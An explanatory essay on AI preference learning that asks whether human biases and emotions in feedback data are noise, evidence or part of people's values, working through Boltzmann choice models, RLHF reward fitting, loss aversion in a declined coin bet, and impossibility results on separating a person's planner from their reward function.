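# Human Emotions and Biases in AI Preference Learning: Noise or Signal?

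## Learning what people want from what they do

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from their choices, ratings and reactions. Engineers use it when they cannot write down an objective. They can make checkmate the goal of a chess program, for example, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or considerate driving.

Behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people want. People misclick, get tired, give in to temptation and choose in anger. A system that learns from their behaviour must assume something about how these imperfections relate to what they want, and researchers disagree about what that should be. Many treat departures from rational choice as random error. Others see systematic distortions, which a system could model and even learn from. Arguably, some departures are also part of what people value, and a system that corrects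 for them would get those values wrong.

### The basic terms

A reward function gives outcomes or actions a numerical score that represents what someone wants. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates both with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat might arrive at a policy of switching the heater on below 70°F and off at 70°F or above. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and the machine finds a policy by trial and error.

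Preference learning works backwards from behaviour to reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, forgetfulness, false beliefs and biases. Someone who wants to catch a train but misreads the timetable has an ordinary reward function and a faulty planner, but an observer on the platform sees only a person arriving late.

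Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that, unlike simple imitation, this lets a machine that has inferred the goal outperform the person it learned from and pursue the goal in new surroundings. A machine that only imitates a person also repeats that person's mistakes, such as arriving too late for a train.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies a related idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Engineers first train a model to answer questions. They then ask people which of several answers they prefer, and use these comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Lambert remarks that the RLHF literature seldom mentions IRL, although the two problems are closely related, since both involve inferring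 a reward function from human behaviour.

Lambert points out that "value" means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of AI alignment. The debate about biases and emotions is about values in a broad version of the ethical sense, which covers whatever a person cares about.

Economists linked preferences to choices long before AI researchers did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. His proposal was influential at the time, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) connects both IRL and RLHF with this tradition of "revealed preference". *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem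 for behaviour that is already optimal, and found that even then a large set of reward functions fits the same policy. RLHF took something like its present form in 2017, when researchers trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between stretches of play. Researchers applied it to language models from 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous. Lambert now describes RLHF as one part of a longer process called "post-training", alongside methods that reward a model for answers a computer can check.

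### Noise, bias and emotion

Noise is unsystematic error that averages out over many choices, whereas bias is a systematic departure from a standard of rational choice, so collecting more data reduces only noise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this distinction to people paid to compare chatbot answers. Raters' errors average out over many labels if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but an influence that shifts judgements in one direction for months remains after averaging and can end up in the reward model. The paper proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that the emotional state of raters who work under stress is such an influence. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) likewise treats real human feedback as systematically biased.

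Mistaking bias for noise can lead an observer to infer the opposite of what a person wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who assumes that people choose what they want, apart from occasional random errors, will conclude from a year of smoking that this person wants to smoke. The observer may predict the person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

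A few biases recur in this literature. Loss aversion is the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes a gain of the same size. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones, so a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) describes anchoring as the tendency to adjust too little from a number one has already considered.

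Emotion is harder to define. Philosophers and psychologists have understood emotions as experiences, evaluations and motivations, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every theory in these traditions is open to counterexamples. Fear of a dog is plausibly all three: an unpleasant feeling, an appraisal of the dog as dangerous, and an urge to back away. Valence is the positive or negative quality of a feeling or evaluation, negative for fear and positive for relief. None of these definitions makes an emotion a bias. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that it is still debated whether emotions make people's thoughts and actions more or less rational, so the designer of a learning system has no good reason to assume in advance that emotions are errors.

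### A declined bet

Suppose a person is offered a bet on a coin toss that pays $110 on heads and loses $100 on tails. On average the bet is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = 5 dollars, but the person declines it. An AI assistant that manages some of their money saw them decline, and must decide what to do about the next such offer.

Perhaps the person refused the bet by mistake. They care about money and usually take favourable bets, but they misheard the odds or answered without thinking. In that case, the assistant should expect them to accept next time. It can offer the bet again, and if it has authority to act alone, it should accept on their behalf.

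Perhaps the refusal was a distortion. In that case, the person still cares only about money, but loss aversion makes them give the $100 loss more weight than it should have by their own standards. Asking again won't help, because the same distortion will produce the same answer. The assistant should take the bet for them, if they have given it that authority, or present such offers in a way that avoids the distortion. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) discusses a more generous bet, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200. Many people might refuse one such bet, but virtually everybody would want a hundred of them together, which would yield $5,000 on average with a 1-in-2,300 chance of losing any money.

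Or perhaps the person has a real concern about losing. They would take the loss as a defeat, or lie awake over it, and an average of $5 is poor compensation. Here the assistant should decline the next bet without troubling them. It might also look at their savings and move some into steadier investments, at the price of a slightly lower return. (Rabin's package of a hundred bets would suit this person too, because it almost never loses. The single bet would not.)

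Rabin argues that people's refusal of a bet to gain $110 or lose $100 cannot be due to each extra dollar mattering a little less than the one before. If it were, the $110 just above a person's present wealth would be worth no more to them in total than the $100 just below it. The upper dollars would then be worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as the lower ones. Since the value of a dollar only falls as wealth rises, the top dollar in this $210 range would be worth at most 10/11 as much as the bottom one. If the person would still refuse the bet when $210 richer, the value of a dollar would fall by at least another eleventh. After a hundred such steps, the person would be $21,000 richer and would value an extra dollar at less than a ten-thousandth of what it was worth at the start.

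Suppose a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, and does so only because an extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are. Rabin's theorem shows that they would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large, which is absurd. Rabin shows that similar absurdities follow even if the person refuses the bet only over a limited range of wealth. His preferred explanation is loss aversion, which fits the refusal well, but that doesn't settle whether loss aversion distorts people's choices or reflects something they care about.

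If the person counts each dollar lost as heavily as λ dollars gained, they refuse the bet whenever 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × λ × 100 is below zero, or whenever λ is above 1.1. If λ is 2, they value the bet at −$45. If loss aversion is a distortion, the reward function just counts dollars, and λ belongs in the planner, where it leads to the wrong choice. If loss aversion is a real concern, λ belongs in the reward function, and the planner makes the right choice. The refusals are identical either way, so watching the person turn down another thousand coin tosses would not show which account is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a much more general version of this result and concluded that an observer has to bring "normative assumptions" that no observation can supply.

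What the assistant does next depends entirely on where its designers put λ. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued for this reason that the model of human error is "the main affair" in learning from people, since it determines which parts of their behaviour a machine keeps and which it discards. Better prediction cannot replace a model of error, because even a perfectly accurate model of the person in the example would reproduce their refusal of the bet, which would not help them if the refusal was a mistake.

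### Two senses of "signal"

People who work with human data often ask whether an irregularity in it is noise or signal. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert asks this about disagreement between raters. When applied to biases and emotions, this phrasing combines two separate questions.

One question is whether a bias or emotion is evidence about values, meaning that it helps an observer infer what a person wants. Loss aversion can be evidence even if it is pure distortion. Suppose an observer knows that a person weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2), and sees them accept a coin toss that wins a weekend by the sea on heads and loses $100 on tails. The observer can infer that the weekend is worth more than $200 to them. An observer who ignored loss aversion would infer only that it is worth more than $100. Emotions can also be evidence. If the person winces at the thought of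 tails, that is a sign that $100 matters to them, whatever they then choose.

The other question is whether the bias or emotion is part of the person's values, so that removing it would change what the assistant should aim at. Suppose the person wakes up tomorrow with λ at 1, and so is no longer loss averse. If loss aversion was a distortion, they still want what they always wanted and will now get more of it. But if it reflected something they cared about, they have stopped caring about it, and an assistant that caused this would have changed the person instead of serving them.

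*Terminal Bias*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, criticizes people for mistaking biases such as risk aversion for things worth having for their own sake. But the post defines risk aversion as a bias only for an agent whose goals do not include being averse to risk, and whether the person offered the coin bet has such a goal is what is in dispute. Their choices may also reflect such a goal only in part. A person might, on calm reflection, give losses a weight of 1.05 but choose as though the weight were 2. Some of their loss aversion would then reflect what they value, but refusing the bet would still be a mistake, because it is worth taking at a weight of 1.05.

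Some cases are less contested. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong considers how changing one detail affects what people will pay for chocolates. If they first think about the last two digits of their social security number, the price they offer moves towards those digits, and hardly anyone would claim that people really value paying sums close to a number they have just heard. If the seller is very rude, Armstrong expects them to offer less, and expects opinions to divide about whether that is a bias. If the chocolates are disgusting, they should also offer less, and almost everyone would call that a preference. Armstrong is somewhat optimistic because people largely agree on how to classify these cases, even though the prices alone do not distinguish them.

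The digits also show that the two questions can have different answers. They shift the price systematically, so an observer who knows the digits can correct for them and better estimate what the chocolates are worth to the buyer. The shift is therefore useful to the observer, even though it is not part of what the buyer wants. The word "noise" is ambiguous in a similar way. Statisticians use it to mean error that averages out, and loss aversion does not average out. Someone who dismisses loss aversion as noise usually means that it ought not to count, and averaging can't show whether that is true.

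## The random-error model of human choice and where it fails

Most systems that learn from people assume that people usually choose the better option and that their mistakes are random. The standard mathematical form of this assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which worse mistakes are less likely. Under this model, a person will often pick the slightly worse of two sandwiches, but hardly ever a mouldy one.

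### The Boltzmann model

Write r(A) for the reward a person gets from option A. The model gives every option a weight of exp(β × r), where β is a number that cannot be negative. The probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

P(A) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)) + exp(β r(C)) + …]

If there are only two options, dividing the top and bottom by exp(β r(A)) leaves:

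P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(A) − r(B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve usually written σ, applied to β times the difference in reward. Statisticians call this two-option form the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Economists call it the binary logit model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that reward learning in RLHF amounts to estimating this model.

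One of the formula's origins is a 1959 proposal by the psychologist Duncan Luce that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu should leave that ratio at two to one. It follows that each option has a fixed weight and that people choose in proportion to the weights. Writing the weights as exp(β × r) gives the Boltzmann model.

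*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes another derivation, in which noise is literally a random amount that raises or lowers a person's reward for each option every time they choose. The person then picks the option with the highest resulting reward. If the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly logistic.

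The same formula also describes someone who maximizes their expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of their choices (a measure of randomness). Brian Ziebart and colleagues built maximum-entropy IRL on this idea in 2008. Because their method deals with sequences of actions, it replaces the reward of a single option with the total reward a person can expect after taking an action. The algorithm then looks for the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) treats this method as equivalent to assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational.

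RLHF uses the two-option form. For each comparison, the reward model scores the answers the rater chose and rejected, and the training loss is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives the standard objective as the average of this loss over all comparisons. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, 0.69 if it scores both the same, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss, which is the same as making the raters' choices as probable as possible.

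### What β does

At β = 0 a person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more often. If A is better than B by 1 unit of reward, they choose A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. The second figure would be the same if β were 1 and A were better by 5 units. The probability depends only on the product of β and the reward difference, so a researcher cannot tell from comparisons alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

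For this reason engineers often leave β out. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that earlier work tended either to omit it, which sets it to 1, or to fix it at a rule-of-thumb value for every kind of feedback. This does no harm if the aim is to rank options from one source. It matters more when a system combines feedback from several people or of several kinds, because the system must then weight each source by its reliability.

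In the Boltzmann model, mistakes reveal how strong a person's preferences are. If someone picks the worse of two options 27% of the time, we can infer how close the two are in value, but if they always picked the better one, we would learn only which they prefer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different genres of film. If the observer knows only that the viewer's average loss from choosing worse films shrinks towards zero, the observer can do well at identifying the best film by guessing whichever one the viewer picked last. But no method can guarantee to recover how much better the best film is than the others. If the viewer's choices instead follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β, and their estimates of the films improve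 quickly enough, the observer can use how often they choose each film to recover the whole reward function, up to a constant. The observer's conclusions about the strength of preferences therefore depend on an assumption about the pattern of mistakes.

### When the majority is biased

Suppose 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The loss is lowest when σ(β[r(A) − r(B)]) equals 0.75, so the fitted difference β[r(A) − r(B)] is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1.

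Now suppose the raters get careless and choose at random in a fifth of the comparisons. The share choosing A falls to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%, and the fitted difference falls to about 0.85. It would fall further if the raters were more careless, but it would stay above zero as long as they paid attention to some of the comparisons. This kind of random error makes a preference look weaker than it is but does not reverse it, and with enough data even a faint preference shows up.

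Bias can reverse the learned ranking. Suppose raters would choose answer A over answer B only 40% of the time by their own standards, but A is longer and they are drawn to length. Without the bias, the fitted difference would be ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4, and B would rank higher. The bias adds about 1.5, which raises the difference to 1.1 and puts A on top. After 100 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.65 to 1.55. After 10,000, it runs from 1.05 to 1.14, so the extra data increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

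Changing β does not help. The fitted gap in reward is 2.2 if the designer sets β to 0.5, and 0.11 if they set it to 10. A has the higher reward in both cases, because dividing a positive number by a positive β leaves it positive. A negative β would put B ahead, but it would also reverse every comparison that the raters got right.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds a similar split between two sources of error when the learner's information is distorted rather than the raters' judgement. In one simulation, the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the learner works from distorted descriptions of what they compared. In the paper's upper bound on the learner's error, more data shrink the statistical part, and the rest comes mainly from the distortion and from a second bias that the fitting method introduces.

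Training a language model on the learned reward can amplify the effects of errors in that reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that even a reward model that is accurate on average over the comparisons will score some outputs too highly, and that optimization tends to favor those outputs. It lists overly long answers as one symptom. In the example above, raters saw a few answers that were somewhat too long, but a language model trained on the learned reward can produce answers longer than any they saw.

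### The declined bet again

In the coin toss that pays $110 or loses $100, the person's error is not random, but the designer assumes it is. Suppose the person declines the bet 80 times out of 100. The Boltzmann model can fit these choices in very different ways, depending on which reward functions the designer allows.

A flexible reward function can give accepting and declining any scores. The fitted difference is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.4, in favour of declining. This fits the data perfectly, and an assistant that uses it will decline the next bet. The designer may have described departures from rational choice as noise, but the fitted model treats the 20 acceptances as noise and the person's loss aversion as one of their values.

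If the reward function counts only money, accepting is worth $5 on average and declining is worth $0. The model's probability of accepting is σ(5β), which is at least 50% for any β ≥ 0, so the closest it can get to the observed 20% is at β = 0. Under this fit, the person chooses at random and their choices reveal nothing about what they want. This is a poor explanation, because someone choosing at random would have less than a one in a billion chance of declining 80 or more of 100 bets. A designer who checked the fit would notice that something was wrong, but couldn't tell from the model what it was.

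A designer who suspected loss aversion could add the weight λ on losses. The 80% refusal rate would then fit λ = 2 with β = 0.031 per dollar and λ = 1.5 with β = 0.069 equally well. A second bet, with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, would distinguish the two pairs, because the person would accept it half the time under the first and 85% of the time under the second. Neither bet would show whether λ belongs in the planner or in the reward function.

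Reward models in RLHF are large neural networks, flexible enough to easily represent a liking for length or flattery if raters' choices contain one. So although the random-error model treats deviations as noise, using it can in practice mean treating biases as values. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* makes the related criticism that a fixed β assumes uniform random noise, and proposes setting β separately for each comparison.

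### Choices that no single reward function fits

Even a flexible reward function cannot represent circular preferences, because its scores put all the options in a single order. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people's preferences are sometimes circular because different qualities decide different comparisons. A reader might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter.

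*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which the best-fitting scores are misleading. Raters compare four answers, a, b, c and d. They prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time, so these preferences form a cycle. When a and b are compared with c and d, the raters favour a and b on average, if the comparisons are measured in log-odds (the scale on which 75% became 1.1) and weighted by how often the language model gives each answer. Yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives a and b a lower average score than c and d. The numbers were chosen to prove that this can happen, so they don't show how often it does.

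Pooling choices from people with different preferences can also distort the fitted reward, even if each person fits the Boltzmann model exactly. Aouad and colleagues analyse a population in which 70% mildly like an option and the rest strongly dislike it. If the option is worth 1 to the first group and −10 to the second, and the alternative is worth 0 to everyone, the option's average value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so on average people are much better off without it. But the first group picks it 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so it wins about 51% of all comparisons and gets a positive fitted reward. This happens because people who already reject an option almost every time can't reject it much more often, however strongly they dislike it.

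Their remedy is to fit only which option wins each comparison and ignore the margin. In simulations with artificial personas based on real people, this cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The method's guarantee holds only if individual tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, and in the example above they are not. The method also follows the majority on each pair, so it would not remove a bias that most people share.

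### Estimating β from people

Comparisons cannot identify β when the reward is unknown, so Ghosal and colleagues first gave people a known goal. They measured how reliably each person's feedback served that goal by choosing the β that made the feedback most probable, then used this β to infer a goal they treated as unknown.

Most of their tests used simulated people who moved around a grid of squares whose colours carried different rewards. The simulated people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of routes, or stopped a robot partway along its route. The learner fitted β using five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown reward function from five more. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model but made many mistakes, the fitted β gave much better results than the default of 1 and did almost as well as the true β.

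Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. Suppose a person mistakenly chooses an option worth 2 units of reward less than the best one. Under their true reward function, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−2β). This is 14% at β = 1 but 0.005% at β = 5, so a learner that assumes the person is very reliable will practically rule out the true reward function after one mistake. A learner that sets β too low only learns more slowly. If the person never errs, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner uses. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure of β to choose a low value.

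The value of β matters here because this learner had very little data and could not freely rescale the rewards to make up for a wrong value, since it had only 1,000 candidate reward functions to choose from.

Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people systematic biases that no value of β could describe correctly. Some were short-sighted, some focused mainly on the most intense moments of an experience, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic. Fitting β still made the learner's errors less serious for the first two biases, but not for optimism, and the learner often did much worse than one that knew the true bias. Fitting failed for optimism partly because the best β changed with the person's goal, so a value from calibration did not carry over. For short-sighted people, much the same β worked whatever the goal. When short-sightedness or optimism was extreme, all the candidate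 reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well, so no choice of β could help.

This finding is compatible with the point that no positive β can reverse a biased majority. A lower β makes the learner trust the feedback less and keep more candidates open, but it doesn't show in which direction the feedback is wrong. This caution helps a lot after five pieces of feedback but very little after a million comparisons that all lean the same way, because the learner will end up at the wrong answer even if it gives each comparison little weight.

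The team also ran a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations through a deliberately slippery control system and answered easier comparison questions. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. The simulations suggest this is because demonstrations were the most informative feedback from reliable people, while comparisons were more informative from unreliable ones, so a system with the wrong β requests the wrong kind. The sample was small, and because the researchers told participants which goals to pursue, the study measured how well people communicate a goal and leaves open how well the method would recover goals of their own.

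*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) gives each kind of feedback its own formula. For example, a rating depends on which thresholds the reward falls between, and a person becomes more likely to stop a robot as its poor decisions add up. Learning from all the kinds together recovered rewards better than learning from any one of them. But each formula still treats errors as random, so combining ratings and comparisons would not remove a bias that affects both.

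### How wrong the model can be

Nobody thinks the Boltzmann model describes people exactly, so it matters how much error a learner that uses it can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for a learner with unlimited data. If only β is wrong, the learner will still rank all policies correctly, but any other mistake in the model removes that guarantee.

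The model tolerates much more error when a learner only needs to find the best policy, which is often the case. People can then make any pattern of mistakes, as long as the best action in every situation is still the one they are most likely to take, whereas a model that assumes people never make mistakes tolerates no error at all. Careless button-pressing meets this condition. The attraction to long answers does not, and neither does loss aversion in the declined bet, if it is a mistake, because in both cases the worse option became the more popular one. A bias too weak to change what people usually do can therefore be harmless for this purpose, although it will still distort how strong their preferences seem.

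Hong and colleagues asked how quickly the inferred reward becomes less accurate as the model of the person gets worse. They first proved that when actions can vary continuously, as in steering, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model while the inferred reward is badly wrong. In their example, someone chooses a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown quantity θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. The person follows the Boltzmann model except when θ is almost 0, when they hugely overvalue a tiny range around one number, say 1. An observer who sees them choose 1 concludes that θ is close to 1, when it is actually close to 0. The range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model.

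Hong and colleagues regard such cases as contrived, because the bias affects exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. They also proved, more encouragingly, that the squared error in the inferred reward, averaged over possible datasets, is at most 2/c times the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. This requires that a single true reward function fits the data best and that the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave, with c measuring how strongly. Roughly, log-concavity means that if raising some part of the reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. This can fail even in a simple grid, such as one in the paper where moving up is the best choice when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

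The guarantee can be very loose. A short-sighted person has too low a discount factor, which is the share of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. The paper's grid experiments have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a correct discount factor of 0.98. If the person's factor is 0.97, the formula for short-sightedness guarantees only that the divergence is at most 500, although the reward to be inferred lies between 1 and 4.

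The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the bias did. They found the same in a spacecraft-landing game, where some simulated players misjudged the thrusters and others were still learning. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the way these people played.

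Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the hopeful result's assumption that a single reward function best fits a person's behaviour, since usually many fit equally well. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions. A very faint preference for tea over coffee is numerically close to a very faint preference for coffee over tea, but the two lead to opposite choices. Their own measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated.

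By this measure, they found that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can ruin the inference. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.9, and consider a bonus of 90 now followed by a cost of 100 one step later. To this person the package is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. Attaching it to one of the routes they might take would not change their behaviour, so watching them cannot reveal whether it is part of their reward function. An observer who believes the factor is 0.95 would value the package at 90 − 0.95 × 100 = −5. If the package were a thousand times larger, it would still be worth 0 to the person, but the observer would value it at −5,000, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about. The observer is then left with reward functions that explain the behaviour equally well but recommend opposite routes. The same happens if the observer is slightly wrong about how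 the person thinks the world works. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate had supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results. The later proof shows that this is not guaranteed, and published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

These proofs concern the worst case, so one bizarre reward function is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that knowing more about what the person might want could rule such functions out. Hong and colleagues' experiments built in much of this knowledge, because the learner had to find only one number, either the reward for reaching a goal or the position of a landing pad. A chatbot's reward model has to score every possible answer to every possible question, so the experiments are weak evidence that small errors stay small in such a model.

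These results are better evidence that improving the model of human error is worthwhile. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Chan and colleagues simulated a range of named biases and also found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduced them.

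## Why behaviour alone cannot separate bias from value

If a better model of human error improves inference, a system might learn that model too, from the same behaviour it uses to learn the reward function. Christiano called the most favourable version of this task the "easy goal inference problem". The observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open. Simple error models work well enough in narrow tasks such as driving across town, but he doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thought that progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question was badly posed than to answer it.

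### Every reward fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann gave a mathematical reason for this pessimism. They model a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1. A situation can include everything that has happened so far, so R can score refusing a bet after a bad day differently from refusing it after a good one. The planner p turns any such R into a policy. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

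The observer knows the person's policy π completely. They can already predict everything the person would do, so they would learn nothing by watching for longer. Their only remaining task is to split π into a planner and a reward function.

The theorem is that any reward function R is compatible with any policy π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

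This planner is absurd, but no behaviour could rule it out. The same difficulty arises for an observer who reasons with probabilities. To judge how well a reward function explains the behaviour, they have to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The last factor is the probability of each planner before the observer has seen anything, so it must come from something other than the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is without a further premise.

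A bound that Armstrong and Mindermann take from Tom Everitt and colleagues limits how well even a cautious policy can do across everything a person might want. Regret is the gap between the reward that the assistant's policy earns and the most it could have earned. For any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

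Let R be the reward function with the widest gap, D, between the best and worst achievable totals. The assistant's total under R lies between the two. Its regret is the distance from the best total if the person wants R, and the distance from the worst if the person wants −R. These distances add up to D, so at least one is D/2 or more.

Suppose that, for the declined bet, the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. An assistant that always accepts has a regret of 2 if declining was right. If it tosses a coin to decide, its average regret is 1 whichever decision was right, and no strategy can guarantee a lower average. The person's refusal doesn't help, because it is compatible with either decision being right.

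### Four strange accounts of the declined bet

Results of this kind often matter less once the observer prefers simple explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, but people choose the line because it is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity does not help in the same way here, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. They construct three such pairs, which they call degenerate.

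The indifferent planner returns the policy π for any reward function, so it can be paired with one that is zero everywhere. On this account, the person who refused to risk $100 for a chance of $110 wants nothing, and their refusal didn't express a preference. An assistant acting on this reward function would have no reason to prefer one use of their money over another.

The greedy planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. It is paired with a reward function that gives 1 for the action π specifies in each situation and 0 for any other. Under this account, everything the person does is exactly what they want, including declining the bet, misreading the train timetable and smoking the cigarette they regretted, so an assistant that accepts it will copy every mistake.

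The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function gives −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, so this person always makes the worst choice available. The assistant should accept the bet and, in general, do anything except what the person would do.

A further construction starts from an account that people might take seriously. Suppose R counts dollars and p is a loss-averse planner that gives losses twice their proper weight. Write −p for the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p does. Given −R, it reverses the sign back to R and returns the same policy as before:

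(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

On this account, the person wants to lose as much money as possible but is very bad at it, so the assistant should look for the worst bets on the market. All four accounts, and the sensible one, imply the same response to every possible bet.

### Simplicity and its limits

To compare these accounts, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, and a few more lines of code can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. So if the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits to describe and the extra code takes 500, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,500 bits. Reversing the signs in a sensible pair also adds very little to its complexity.

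Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language in which the extra code is short. The result fails in some contrived languages, such as one in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Which languages count as reasonable is an open question, and here they rely on argument rather than proof. For example, the greedy planner only picks the largest of several numbers, which takes just a short loop in ordinary languages.

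They conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible pairs are more complicated than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair is one that matches human judgements about what is rational, and they argue that these judgements contain a great deal of detail. For example, a sensible pair must include the exact strength of anchoring, not just its existence, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The judgements also vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people disagree about which answer to a famous puzzle about gambles is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

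These are good reasons to think that a sensible pair is complicated, but the policy is complicated too, since it is the output of a human brain. If brains produce behaviour by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, the shortest description of the behaviour might contain both. The sensible pair would then be among the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. A small difference can matter a lot, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. If the sensible pair were 20 bits shorter than a rival, it would be about a million times as probable. The proof shows only that degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, so whether a preference for simplicity would select one of them depends on the conjecture.

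The reversed pair is harder to dismiss this way because it differs from the sensible pair by two minus signs. Which of the two is shorter may depend on whether the language represents goals as rewards to maximize or penalties to minimize, a feature of the language that is unrelated to the person.

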